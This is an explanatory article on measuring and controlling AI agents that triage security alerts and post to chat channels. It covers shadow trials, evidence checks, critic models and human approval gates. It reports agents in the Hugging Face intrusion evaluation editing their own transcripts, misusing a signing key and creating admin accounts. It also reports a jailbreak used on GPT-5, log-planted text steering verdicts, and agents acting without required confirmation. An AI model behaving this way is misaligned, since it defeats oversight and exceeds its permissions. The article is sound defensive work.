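Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. In one design, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Having the model review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and in another it corrected 25 but reversed 132.

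The researchers then built a sixth design, AIDA. One instance of the model proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge decides, with stricter requirements for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised about 12 false alarms. So the agent's design can change the miss rate more than tenfold, even with the same model.

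But the 3.1% mostly reflects two kinds of web-server scanning, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The other five came from scanning for network services and from privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains more powerful access rights, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but responders badly need to hear about privilege escalation. In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed only one of 20 attack alerts.

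AIDA's warnings would also be right less often in everyday use. In the main test, where 18% of the alerts were real, 95% of its warnings were correct. If only 1% of alerts were real and the error rates stayed the same, AIDA would raise about 12 false alarms for every 10 correct warnings.

In a separate test by Jajodia and colleagues, which used 55 real alerts and 80 false ones, newer models missed few attacks. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the real alerts and all the false ones, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 real and 73 false, and DeepSeek-Reasoner recognised 51 real and 68 false. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 47 real alerts but only 46 false ones, so it would have sent analysts to investigate 34 harmless events.

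The models explain only part of the difference from ALERT-BENCH. Jajodia and colleagues gave each agent a network recording that contained the relevant evidence, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH had to find the evidence themselves. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to make it complete the tasks. Without the jailbreak, a company might have received refusals, as Hugging Face did from commercial models during its investigation.

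Neither study covers the GPT-6 series. The newest commercial models in the March 2026 study by Jajodia and colleagues are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. ALERT-BENCH, which came out in October, includes newer open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Error rates are generally falling, so today's best models probably miss fewer attacks than these results suggest. But a team can't infer its agent's miss rate from the model's size. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 300 alerts with different models. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 caught 93% of the attacks, while the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS caught 61%.

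### Using a model to grade the reports

Checking reports takes analysts' time, so a team may want another model to do it. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) examined how closely a model's grades match those of experienced practitioners. The researchers built a checklist from 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 people who write or review security reports. Practitioners then used it to score 40 real reports and 10 written by a model, rating each item, such as whether the report gives evidence for its conclusion, from one to five. This produced 755 scores for comparison.

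The researchers' grading system, MESSALA, combines a quick general assessment with a detailed check of each item. They ran it with six models and measured the rank correlation between its scores and the practitioners', where 1 means that both put the items in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation ranged from 0.38 with Gemma 3 to 0.66 with GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers consider about 0.6 acceptable. With GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA's scores still typically differed from the practitioners' by almost one point on the five-point scale.

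Another test used 44 good reports with planted defects, such as a conclusion with its reasons removed. MESSALA clearly identified the problem in 29 reports, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. A simpler prompt clearly identified the problem in 16 and missed it in 13.

These results are useful for improving how reports are written, but they don't show that a model can measure how often reports are false. MESSALA has only the report and not the logs behind it, so it can flag a conclusion that lacks supporting evidence but can't detect that the agent misread a timestamp. All 40 real reports labeled the alert harmless, so the study offers little evidence about grading reports that warn of a threat. A team could use a model grader to pick out weak reports for analysts to examine, but it still needs people with access to the logs to establish the error rate.

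### Running a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the agent investigates live alerts and writes reports as it normally would, but only evaluators see the reports. The analysts on duty handle the same alerts as usual. Before the trial, the team should write down what it will count as a harmful error, for example one that would probably have made a reader stop investigating a real attack or take a disruptive action needlessly. Otherwise the team will be tempted to excuse errors once it has seen them.

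The agent should write each report when it would normally post it. CLUE can read Slack, and an agent with similar access that runs an hour late could find the analysts' conclusion in the channel and repeat it. Its score would be excellent but wouldn't measure how well it performs before anyone has discussed the alert.

**Choosing the reports.** A simple random sample contains mostly routine dismissals, often from a few noisy detection rules. To avoid this, Tsegai and colleagues grouped harmless alerts by detection rule and attack alerts by stage before sampling. A team can group its reports by rule and verdict, then sample the rare kinds more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

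Suppose an agent writes 9,000 dismissals and 500 warnings in a month. Evaluators check 200 of the dismissals and find 2 wrong, then check 100 of the warnings and find 10 wrong. These samples suggest about 90 wrong dismissals and 50 wrong warnings for the month, or 140 errors in 9,500 reports, which is 1.5%. Pooling the samples and reporting 12 errors in 300, or 4%, would be a mistake because it gives the warnings too much weight. The estimate of 90 is rough because it is based on only two errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 320.

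The team can't measure how many threats the agent misses from live alerts alone, because too few of them are real attacks. If 1% of alerts are real, a random sample of 300 contains about three attacks. The team therefore has to add more, by replaying logs from past incidents or asking its own testers to stage attacks. It should hide any write-up of the old incidents from the agent. If the agent catches all of 60 added attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%. The miss rate for real intrusions could be higher, because attackers may do something the team didn't think of.

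Two analysts should each examine the alert and the logs and reach a verdict before they see the agent's report or each other's answer. Otherwise the agent's explanation could bias their verdicts. Okada and colleagues took similar precautions. Their evaluators scored only reports from sites they weren't responsible for, and couldn't see one another's scores until everyone had finished.

The analysts will sometimes disagree. When two experienced people tried Okada and colleagues' checklist on ten real reports, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item only a little over 60% of the time. A third analyst can settle disagreements, but the team should keep the original answers so that it can see how often a single analyst is wrong. If analysts miss 8% of the staged attacks and the agent misses 5%, the agent's errors may be a reason to improve the process, but not to prefer an analyst's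 unaided judgment.

After recording their verdicts, the analysts open the agent's report and check its findings, its severity rating and whether it leaves anything out. To test whether the agent reports obstacles, the team can block its access to a log in some investigations and count how many reports mention the block. The team can also run the agent several times on some alerts to see whether its verdict changes, because if it does, a single correct report was partly luck. Anthropic accepts that CLUE may investigate the same alert differently on different days.

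A trial with no harmful errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful errors in 300 reports would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 reports without a harmful error, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. When there are no harmful errors, dividing 3 by the number of reports gives approximately this limit. One harmful error in 300 reports raises the limit to about 1.6%.

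The limit applies only to the kinds of reports in the sample. In the invented trial below, the agent made no harmful errors in 300 reports, but most of those reports were dismissals.

| Kind of post | Reports checked | Harmful errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 240 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Warning | 40 | 0 | 7% |
| Recommended action | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| All posts | 300 | 0 | 1% |

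This team has learned something about how often the agent's dismissals are wrong, but very little about its recommendations. Even for dismissals, 1.2% may be too high. In the earlier cost example, one wrong dismissal in 200 was enough to make review clearly worthwhile. An agent with that error rate has a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 dismissals. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 dismissals without a harmful error.

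The calculation also assumes that each report is a separate test. If 200 of the 300 reports come from the same backup program triggering the same rule, they are in effect one test repeated 200 times. The team should limit how many reports it includes from any one cause and run the trial long enough to cover weekends, software updates and other changes in routine.

If two analysts each spend 20 minutes on every report, checking 300 reports takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. A small team could start with one common type of alert and let the agent post only about that type if it does well. After a month or two, the team should also recheck the alerts that were dismissed, since evidence of an attack sometimes turns up later. A new model, new instructions or access to another log can change the error rate, so the team should run a new trial for each such change. It also needs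 to monitor posted reports after launch.

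## Automatic checks between the draft and the channel

An automatic check usually takes seconds, so it avoids most of the delay that makes human review expensive at night. In the earlier cost example, each minute of delay added $4 per report, so a 15-second check would add $1. The posting service should run the checks, because an agent that holds the chat credential can skip them.

### A fixed format and a link behind each finding

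The draft must first fit a fixed format, with separate fields for the account, time, verdict, severity and each finding. Software can test fields much more reliably than free prose. If the format requires evidence for every stated reason, the draft about Marta's login fails, because the agent ran no search that confirmed "business travel". The agent can then check her calendar or change the line to "reason for travel not confirmed".

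Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* explains why the company stopped relying on instructions alone. Its first prototype, in May 2025, was little more than a 300-word prompt. It produced some excellent investigations but jumped to convenient conclusions in others, and telling the model to question its evidence had mixed success. Slack then divided the work into separate model calls, each with one task and a required output format. This made the process more predictable, but a model can still fail to complete a very complicated format, and it can fill a simple one with invented facts.

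A format can also expose obstacles that the model leaves out. In AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' agent design, ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one returned results, found nothing or failed. A posting service could copy the failed searches from such a record into the report. Marta's responder would then learn that the mail log was unavailable even if the model never mentioned it.

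Each finding also needs a link to the query behind it and that query's results. Software can confirm that the query exists and that the results contain the address or time in the finding. A statement that something did not happen, such as "nothing unusual followed", should link to every search that supports it and show which logs and hours those searches covered.

A verdict can be wrong even when its links are valid. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The models never cited an event that was absent from their evidence, but they wrongly closed so many alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue.

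The software that runs a search should also save the results where the agent can't change them. If an agent can edit the record of its searches, a link to that record proves very little. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* describes a review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which reported that agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

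### Slack's Director, Experts and Critic

Slack uses a second model to check whether the evidence supports each finding. An investigation begins when an agent called the Director sends a question to four Experts, which cover logins and permissions, cloud systems, source code and configuration, and threat intelligence. Each Expert searches its own data and returns findings that cite the searches behind them.

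Another agent, the Critic, then reviews all the findings together. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, the Critic starts from a summary and uses tools to open the cited searches. It can inspect the exact query, the raw result and the list of tools the Expert had, so it can catch an Expert that misread a result, searched the wrong place or received a question it had no data to answer.

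The Critic gives each finding a credibility score from 0 to 1. Slack has published the distribution for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Evidence | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, nothing contradictory | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed support | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor support | 10.4% |
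| 0–0.29 | Misguided | No evidence, or evidence misread | 15.4% |

In total, 25.8% of the findings scored below "plausible". A model gave all of these scores, and Slack publishes no human scores to compare them with, so 25.8% isn't an error rate. Some low-scoring findings may be true but poorly supported, and some "trustworthy" ones may be false.

The distribution is still a good reason to check findings one by one. If each finding independently had a 25.8% chance of scoring below "plausible", a report with five findings would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because weak findings tend to come from the same bad search.

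After scoring, the Critic builds a timeline from its review, the previous timeline and the Director's journal, a running record of decisions and open questions. It includes only events with credible citations and removes repeated entries. If two times conflict, it uses the one with stronger evidence, such as a log entry over an inferred time. It also lists up to three important gaps. The Director reads the result and decides whether to question all the Experts again, follow up with one of them or write the final report.

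In one published example, a suspicious command set off an alert but was part of legitimate monitoring. An Expert judged that the process handled its credentials securely. When the Critic examined the Expert's evidence, it found a credential exposed in the command line of an earlier process, and the Director turned the investigation to that exposure. Slack says its staff referred the problem to the team that owned the service. If the Expert had posted directly to the channel, readers would have seen a false assurance that the credentials were handled securely.

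The other example began with an alert that a kernel module (code that extends the core of an operating system) had been loaded. A developer had only installed a package, and the detection rule had matched "kmod" in a script's name. All four Experts called the alert a false positive, and the Critic scored the timeline 0.83. The Critic also recorded that one analyst agent had searched the wrong path and used an incorrect field name. A channel post should include a note like this so readers know that some of the apparent confirmation came from a faulty search.

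The four matching verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Director had written "Preliminary assessment: false positive" in its journal more than five minutes before it recorded the Experts' agreement, and every agent receives the journal. The verdict was right in this case, but Experts who can read the expected answer don't reach their verdicts independently. Slack warns that sharing too much information between agents encourages confirmation bias.

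### When a second model is a false reassurance

Slack also asks whether the Critic gives "a false sense of assurance", since it is a language model too. Slack answers that the Critic uses a stronger model than the Experts. The Critic also judges only the findings it is given, because models are more likely to invent things when they answer broad questions. The timeline then removes findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. Slack argues that an invented finding can remain in the timeline only if it fits better than any competing real observation.

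This works well against an isolated invention, such as a login that appears in no log, but less well against a plausible explanation with no competing explanation. "Business travel" fits everything the agent found about Marta's login, but the agent could have found the same evidence if a thief had copied her browser cookie and was staying at the hotel.

The results of Tsegai and colleagues support using a separate reviewer. AIDA's separate judge overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts and was right each time, whereas the models that reviewed their own decisions made some wrong reversals. In one of the 31 cases, the investigating model had classified seven successful mail logins in three minutes as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The judge dismissed the alert after a challenger pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same record.

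But all 31 reversals removed false alarms. The judge never overturned a wrong dismissal in that test, so the review did not directly reduce missed threats. A smaller comparison on 300 alerts shows the same pattern. The investigating model alone missed 4 of 54 attacks and raised 5 false alarms, while the full team also missed 4 attacks but raised only 1 false alarm. AIDA's low miss rate seems to come mainly from how it searches for evidence before the review. It made more than twice as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

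Reviewers also miss errors when they and the investigator lack the same data. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one attack after searching for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the investigator, challenger and judge all agreed based on that incomplete evidence. In the main test, three of the seven missed attack alerts came from log lines that matched harmless ones in everything except the time and process number, so a stronger model couldn't have distinguished them using those lines alone.

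A team can use its shadow trial to count how many errors are of this kind. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong reports, 60 contradict evidence the agent had collected and 40 are wrong because the agent never searched the relevant logs. A reviewer that catches 90% of the first group and none of the second catches 54 errors. A reviewer that uses a different company's model might catch a few more of the 60, but catching the other 40 requires new searches. The team would catch more errors by letting the reviewer request those searches, as AIDA's judge can, or by blocking a dismissal until the agent has searched a minimum set of logs.

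### Confidence thresholds

A team may set the posting service to publish only reports whose stated confidence is above some limit, such as 0.9. The limit is meaningful if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the reports it marks 0.9 are right.

Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one scored no better than a constant answer of 50%. The small models that Canale trained for triage gave 0.9 as their confidence in every answer because every training example had contained that number, so a threshold of 0.9 stopped none of their answers. One of these models removed 15 of the 25 attacks that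 its verdict could keep or remove.

A stricter limit can still help when a model's confidence varies. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small commercial model, removed 17 of 39 detected attacks from the queue when it could close alerts at a confidence of 0.7. The number fell to 11 when closing an alert required a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from the detection software, but analysts then received 7.3 false positives a day instead of 2.7.

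Canale found that a rule that ignores the model's self-reports gave more protection. In the recommended system, ordinary software sends the most serious alerts to analysts before any model sees them. Across three simulated companies, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and removed none of them, but it removed four attacks in the next three simulations. A team could apply the same rule to a channel by letting the agent add context to a severe alert but not post a dismissal.

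If a team wants a confidence threshold, it should base it on the agent's accuracy in the shadow trial, not on the confidence the agent states. For example, if the agent stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 200 warnings and was right on 170, the team should treat that confidence as about 85% for warnings. Accuracy is a poor test for dismissals, because nearly all of them will be correct when attacks are rare. The team should instead count how many staged attacks the agent dismisses with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

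### Secrets, duplicates and reach

The posting service should remove secrets just before it posts, after the second model has reviewed the evidence, so that no later rewriting can put them back. For the credential that Slack's Critic found, for example, readers need to know which process exposed it, but the post can name the process and link to a restricted record instead of quoting the command line.

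Software can recognise many access keys by their fixed prefixes or long random strings. It will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it may miss an encoded secret, as the simple log scan at Hugging Face did. Allowing only named fields in posts, such as an account, a time and an event type, is safer than including raw log lines.

Personal data requires more judgment. At first, the responder only needs to know that the address is in Portugal, and naming the hotel would show the whole channel where Marta is sleeping. A template can also begin each finding with the account rather than the person, so that the agent doesn't write "Marta exported the payroll file". But removing every name and address would make some reports useless, since someone may need the address to block it. Those details can stay in the evidence record, where the team can restrict access more tightly.

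**Duplicates.** One attack can set off many alerts. Canale grouped the alerts about each account, machine or other entity over 24 hours, and the recommended system still produced 4.3 groups per detected attack. An agent that posted separately about each group would start about four threads on the same intrusion, and readers might mistake them for independent warnings. The posting service can check whether a new report shares an account, device or address with an existing thread and, if it does, add the report there.

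Merging alerts before the agent judges them is more dangerous than combining its posts. In Canale's first three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every attack it handled stayed visible because another alert about the same attack remained open. If software had merged the alerts about each attack and accepted one verdict for the whole group, a single mistake could have hidden an attack completely. The service should combine the posts, keep the alerts separate and never let an old dismissal suppress a new warning.

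The posting service also needs a fixed list of channels for each type of report. Panther's bot can post only where someone has invited it, and TRM Labs restricts its agent's tools by channel, but more people can join a channel after the bot is invited. Before posting, the service can check how many members the channel has and whether any are from outside the company. If each reader spends two minutes on a wrong post, a channel of 900 people loses 30 hours. The service should also remove mentions that notify everyone, unless the team has approved them for that type of report.

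An hourly limit on posts prevents a faulty agent from flooding the channel. But an attacker could use up the limit by setting off harmless alerts, so severe warnings need a separate allowance. Once the agent reaches the limit, the service should page the on-call responder instead of silently dropping reports.

The team also has to decide what happens when a check stops working. If the second model is unavailable, the service can post warnings marked "unreviewed" and hold dismissals, since the alerts stay open in the meantime. If the secret scanner fails, the service should hold both kinds of report and post only a notice that a report is waiting. If that report is a warning, the service should also page the responder.

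### Text planted in the logs

Attackers write part of the evidence that a security agent reads. A log may record the username someone typed or the web address they requested, and either can contain text meant for the agent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying fault "instruction boundary collapse", in which a model mistakes untrusted content for instructions.

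Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted several kinds of text in synthetic logs and asked GPT-4o mini, an older small model, to analyse them. Without defences, the planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. The strongest defence labelled log fields as untrusted data and limited the model to a few permitted answers, which reduced this to 11.8%. These rates may not carry over to current models, but the differences between tasks are useful when planning direct posting. Without defences, the text succeeded 38% of the time when the model wrote a summary and 21% when it classified a log entry or recommended a response.

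The altered summaries usually left an attack out or played it down, and rarely called it benign. A check of the verdict alone would therefore have passed nearly all of them, and people reading the channel would have had no obvious reason to object.

Newer models resist simple commands better, but a false explanation can still change their verdicts. In Canale's test, commands planted in the logs changed one of flash-lite's decisions and none of Gemini 4's. An attacker who could see the verdicts and try again did much better with innocent-sounding reasons for the activity, which eventually led flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had otherwise kept open and Gemini 4 to close 17%. With the stricter confidence and risk limits, the figures were 30% and 8%.

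Telling the model to treat log text as data won't fully stop it from believing a false explanation that an attacker has planted there, because the explanation doesn't have to be an instruction to mislead the model. The agent needs to confirm the explanation in a record that the attacker can't write to. If a log entry describes an unusual command as approved maintenance, the agent should look for the approval in the change records. Pandey and Bhujang recommend tracking where each field came from and requiring the model to cite the fields that support any benign judgment. A posting service could use those citations to reject a dismissal that rests only on text an outsider could have supplied.

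Independent evidence also helped in Canale's complete system. The attacker chose seven attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4 and failed to hide any of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they give another reason to keep related alerts separate.

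The second model may read the same planted text as the first, so it can make the same mistake. The team can reduce this risk by having the second model start from structured fields and open raw text only when necessary. The posting service should also display quoted log text as plain characters, so that an attacker's link or mention doesn't become active in the channel.

### An intruder inside the chat system

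Messages in the channel can also mislead an agent. In August 2024, Slack patched a flaw in its AI assistant that could, in limited circumstances, have let someone with an account in the same workspace phish colleagues for data (Slack, 2024). Slack found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but the flaw shows that an agent shouldn't trust a message just because it came from the company's own chat system.

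According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also reached the company's internal messaging platform. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* describes an investigation by the startup Parse, according to which the agents tried to search and download private messages from the company's Slack, although it isn't clear that they succeeded. An intruder with permission to write could do more than read the defenders' findings, for example by posting a false "all clear" under the security agent's name.

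A bot's name and picture are easy to copy, so readers need another way to verify a report. The posting service can give each report a number, sign it cryptographically and store the original in a console with a separate login. A responder who sees a surprising dismissal can then look up its number in the console. She shouldn't rely on a link in the message, because an intruder could use one to send her to a fake console.

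A signature proves only that someone had the signing key. During the evaluations behind the Hugging Face intrusion, agents obtained a signing key for OpenAI's software-package store and used it to create administrator credentials that the system accepted as genuine. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. The team should therefore keep the posting service's key away from both the agent and the chat system, and be able to replace it quickly.

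The agent also has to verify the instructions it receives. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that, after the intrusion, OpenAI said new training environments would teach its models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. Training may make an agent harder to fool, but software can apply stricter rules, such as accepting instructions only from listed accounts and requiring a fresh login before anyone changes where the agent posts.

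If responders suspect that someone is reading the channel, they need a backup that the stolen credentials can't open, so a second channel in the same workspace isn't enough. The team should set up an account with another provider in advance, use separate logins and keep the members' phone numbers somewhere that doesn't depend on the company network. People should confirm one another's identity by phone before they share anything, and nobody should post the new location in the old channel.

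The on-call responder also needs a switch that immediately stops the agent from posting to the old channel. The agent shouldn't move to the backup channel automatically, because the intruder may have access to the agent's accounts or be able to read its reports in the console. Until the team has checked the accounts and the console, a person can read the reports and copy useful findings to the backup channel.

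## Human approval steps before a report is posted

In an approval step, a person reviews the agent's draft before it is posted to the incident channel. This person can find out things that automatic checks can't. For example, the checks can confirm that an employee's account signed in through a hotel's network in Lisbon, but they can't establish why she was there. A colleague can phone her, or may remember that the payroll team has a conference that week. The team has to decide who reviews drafts, which drafts need review, and what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond.

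### Five arrangements and the delay each adds

The figures in this table are invented, for a team with several analysts on weekdays and one on-call responder at night.

| Arrangement | Weekday delay | Night delay |
|---|---|---|
| Private draft to the on-call responder | 5 minutes | 10 to 60 minutes |
| Small review channel that feeds the main one | 3 minutes | Until morning, unless a reviewer is on duty |
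| Approval only for certain kinds of post | None for exempt posts, 3 to 5 minutes for the rest | None for exempt posts, 10 to 60 minutes for the rest |
| Ten-minute window for a veto | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Immediate posting, marked "unreviewed" | None | None |

At the earlier example's average of $4 per minute of delay, a five-minute wait for the on-call responder costs $20 per report.

A private draft goes to one person, who can't assume that somebody else has dealt with it. Private drafts suit small teams, and nights when only one person is on duty. They work badly during a large incident, when the on-call responder has little time to review drafts and the agent is probably writing more of them than usual. The team can name a deputy who takes over reviewing them once an incident begins.

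In a review channel, any of several people can review a draft. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of looking within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. The real chance may be lower, because each reviewer may leave the draft to the others. The posting service can avoid this by assigning each draft to one reviewer and offering it to the others only if that person doesn't respond. A review channel suits a daytime team with mixed expertise, since a cloud engineer may recognise a routine deployment that looks alarming to a network analyst. It also limits the harm from a mistake, because fewer people read a wrong draft. But reviewers are often responders too, and may act on a draft before anyone approves it, so drafts in the review channel also need an "unreviewed" label.

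A team that has measured its agent's errors by type can require approval only where mistakes would do serious harm, such as for dismissals, recommended actions, posts that name a person and posts that outsiders will read. The posting service should decide which drafts need approval, because an agent that could label its own draft "context" could exempt it. A rule based on the report's fields, such as holding any draft with an entry under "recommended action", is harder to get around, but the agent might still write "a password reset would stop this" under findings. Panther's rule depends on who started the session, so the agent's wording can't get around it.

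With a veto window, the service shows the draft to a few people and posts it after ten minutes unless one of them objects. The wait costs $40 per report in the earlier example, though a "post now" button lets a reviewer end it early. The window suits routine reports during working hours. At night it mostly adds delay, because nobody is reading the drafts.

Immediate posting under an "unreviewed" label suits urgent warnings, which responders will investigate anyway, but not dismissals. The label is only useful if it makes readers more careful, and at Meta an "AI-generated" label didn't stop an employee from following bad advice. The team should also give each post a named reviewer and a deadline to review it afterwards, and the service should then replace the label with the reviewer's name and the time of the review.

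### An instruction to ask first is not enough

A team could tell the agent to get approval before it posts. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested this kind of instruction with AI agents serving simulated airline customers. The airline's policy required the agent to describe any booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The first time the agent asked, the customer told it to stop asking and make the change, without saying yes.

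Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. Haiku always waited for a "yes" when customers were cooperative, so a team that tested only with such customers would have concluded that the instruction worked. Checking only the results would also have missed violations. In one batch of runs, Haiku broke the rule in 13 tasks but still received full marks in 8 of them because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

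Sikaroudi then had software withhold the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes, and the agents made no unconfirmed changes. This result was partly guaranteed, because the software and the violation count used the same test for "yes". Task completion is more informative, and enforcement didn't significantly reduce it. Haiku completed 105 of 128 tasks with enforcement and 112 without, while GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without.

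Agents face similar pressure in incident channels. A manager might write "can someone just post what the agent found?" without having read the draft, and an agent trying to be helpful could take the message as permission to post.

To make approval binding, the team gives the chat credential to the posting service, and the agent can only submit drafts. The service stores each draft, asks the approver and posts only after she approves it. Without the credential, the agent can't post on its own even if it ignores its instructions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends the same design. In its example, an app writes social media posts, and the component that publishes them includes the approval routine. OWASP also advises against letting the model decide whether an action is allowed. SC Media reports that excessive agency ranks third in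 OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models.

The agent must have no route to the channel that bypasses human approval. Such a route could be a second Slack connector, or permission to comment on a case record that another program copies into Slack. Panther's triage sync is another, because it skips the approval that interactive sessions require.

Sikaroudi recommends an approval button instead of a search for the word "yes", because the search would accept "yes, but not that one". The service should check that the click came from the chat system and that the person is on the list of approvers. That list should exclude the agent's own accounts so that the agent can't approve its own drafts. The service should take the approver's identity from their login, not from text they type. *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and monitoring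 software company Elastic, includes a sample workflow that takes the name from typed text. Its final Slack message prints the reviewer's optional notes after "Approved by", so if the reviewer typed "looks fine", the message would read "Approved by looks fine".

Each approval should release one message, exactly as the approver saw it, to the channel she was shown. *NOMOS* (2026) tested software gates on customer-service agents. In its retail tests, most of the rule violations in otherwise successful tasks were second changes that the agent made after a single "yes". These count as violations only if each change needs its own confirmation, since a customer may have meant to approve the whole batch. But an approver who accepts one incident report can't have meant to accept the next, because the agent hasn't written it yet.

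The service also has to cancel the approval if the draft changes. It can store a digital fingerprint of the approved text and channel, and check the message against it just before posting. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer method that records which parts of an approved action depend on which facts. For example, if a traveller changes one passenger's date, that passenger's flight needs new approval, but the other passenger's booking stays approved. In an incident report, if a late result from the mail log affected one finding, only that finding and the verdict would need new approval. For a five-line report, it's safer to show the approver the whole text again with the changes marked, because an outdated verdict would stay approved if the record missed a dependency.

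The agent also needs instructions for what to do when it can't post. Where Haiku passed without enforcement but failed with it, the usual cause was that Haiku gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear "yes" and ask again. After a rejection, a security agent should instead read the approver's reason, continue investigating and submit a new draft only if something has changed, because resending the same draft would only pester the approver.

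### What the approver must see

Elastic argues that an "Approve" button without evidence leaves the reviewer with only the automation's confidence to judge by. It recommends that the approval request open with the decision the reviewer has to make, followed by the supporting evidence, the exact target, the expected effect and what happens if they decline or do nothing. Elastic wrote this for actions such as clearing a cache. For a report, the target is the audience, and the reviewer also needs to know what the agent failed to check. The request for Marta's first login might contain the following.

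| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Post this report as a reply to the alert? |
| Claim | The full text, ending with "expected behaviour, business travel" |
| Evidence | Usual laptop, recognised by a browser cookie; second-factor check passed; address belongs to a hotel (each with a link to the search) |
| Gaps | No search confirmed the travel; mail log unavailable |
| Audience | Payroll alerts channel, 14 members, none from outside the company |
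| If nobody answers | The draft stays private and the alert stays open |

The line listing the gaps is probably the most useful part, because it shows the approver where she can add something. She can phone Marta, for example, though she can't improve on the agent's search for the owner of an address. Without that line, she would see only four plausible statements and an approval button.

Whether to approve a report can depend on who will read it. "No sign of data theft so far" is a reasonable note to four analysts who know that the mail log is missing, but a wider audience may take it as an assurance that no data was stolen. The approver should therefore be able to choose a smaller channel.

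The reviewer needs to be able to accept, change or reject the draft. A fourth button for "I can't tell" would help, because the service could then send the draft to someone else. Without that button, a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge a report has to either block it or approve something she doesn't understand. Elastic advises asking for one decision and optional notes, and considers a request too vague if the reviewer has to type in the names of machines herself.

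Approval requests must also be easy to find. Elastic warns that paused requests can pile up unnoticed once a team has more than a few of them. Reviewers then need a single list showing each request's age, owner, severity and target.

### TRM Labs' buttons for actions

TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis firm, requires a person to click to approve its AI agent's riskiest actions but lets the agent post without approval. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) describes the agent, which works in Slack on security alerts, code reviews, help-desk questions and software patches. It runs on Claude Opus, has 56 tools and handles about 10,000 interactions a month.

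The agent starts automatically when monitoring software posts an alert in the security-alerts channel. Software first marks off the alert's text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions hidden in it. It then limits the agent to about 25 of the 56 tools. The agent can use these to look up cloud settings, code and internal documents, and to close some alerts. TRM found that the model also chooses tools better when it has fewer of them.

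The agent replies in the alert's own thread. It closes alerts that fit a well-understood, low-risk pattern, adds context to those that need a person's judgment, and escalates the rest with what it has gathered. Over 30 days, it closed about 238 alerts, or 17% of the total, without paging anyone. That implies roughly 1,400 alerts, of which about 1,160, or 39 a day, went to people. The model's work cost about $400, at an average of $0.29 per alert.

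For irreversible actions, the agent analyses the risk and posts a report with Proceed and Cancel buttons. Slack passes the click to TRM's software, so the model never has to interpret whether somebody agreed. A person also has to merge every code change, including the few harmless kinds of infrastructure change that the agent can approve by itself, such as formatting corrections.

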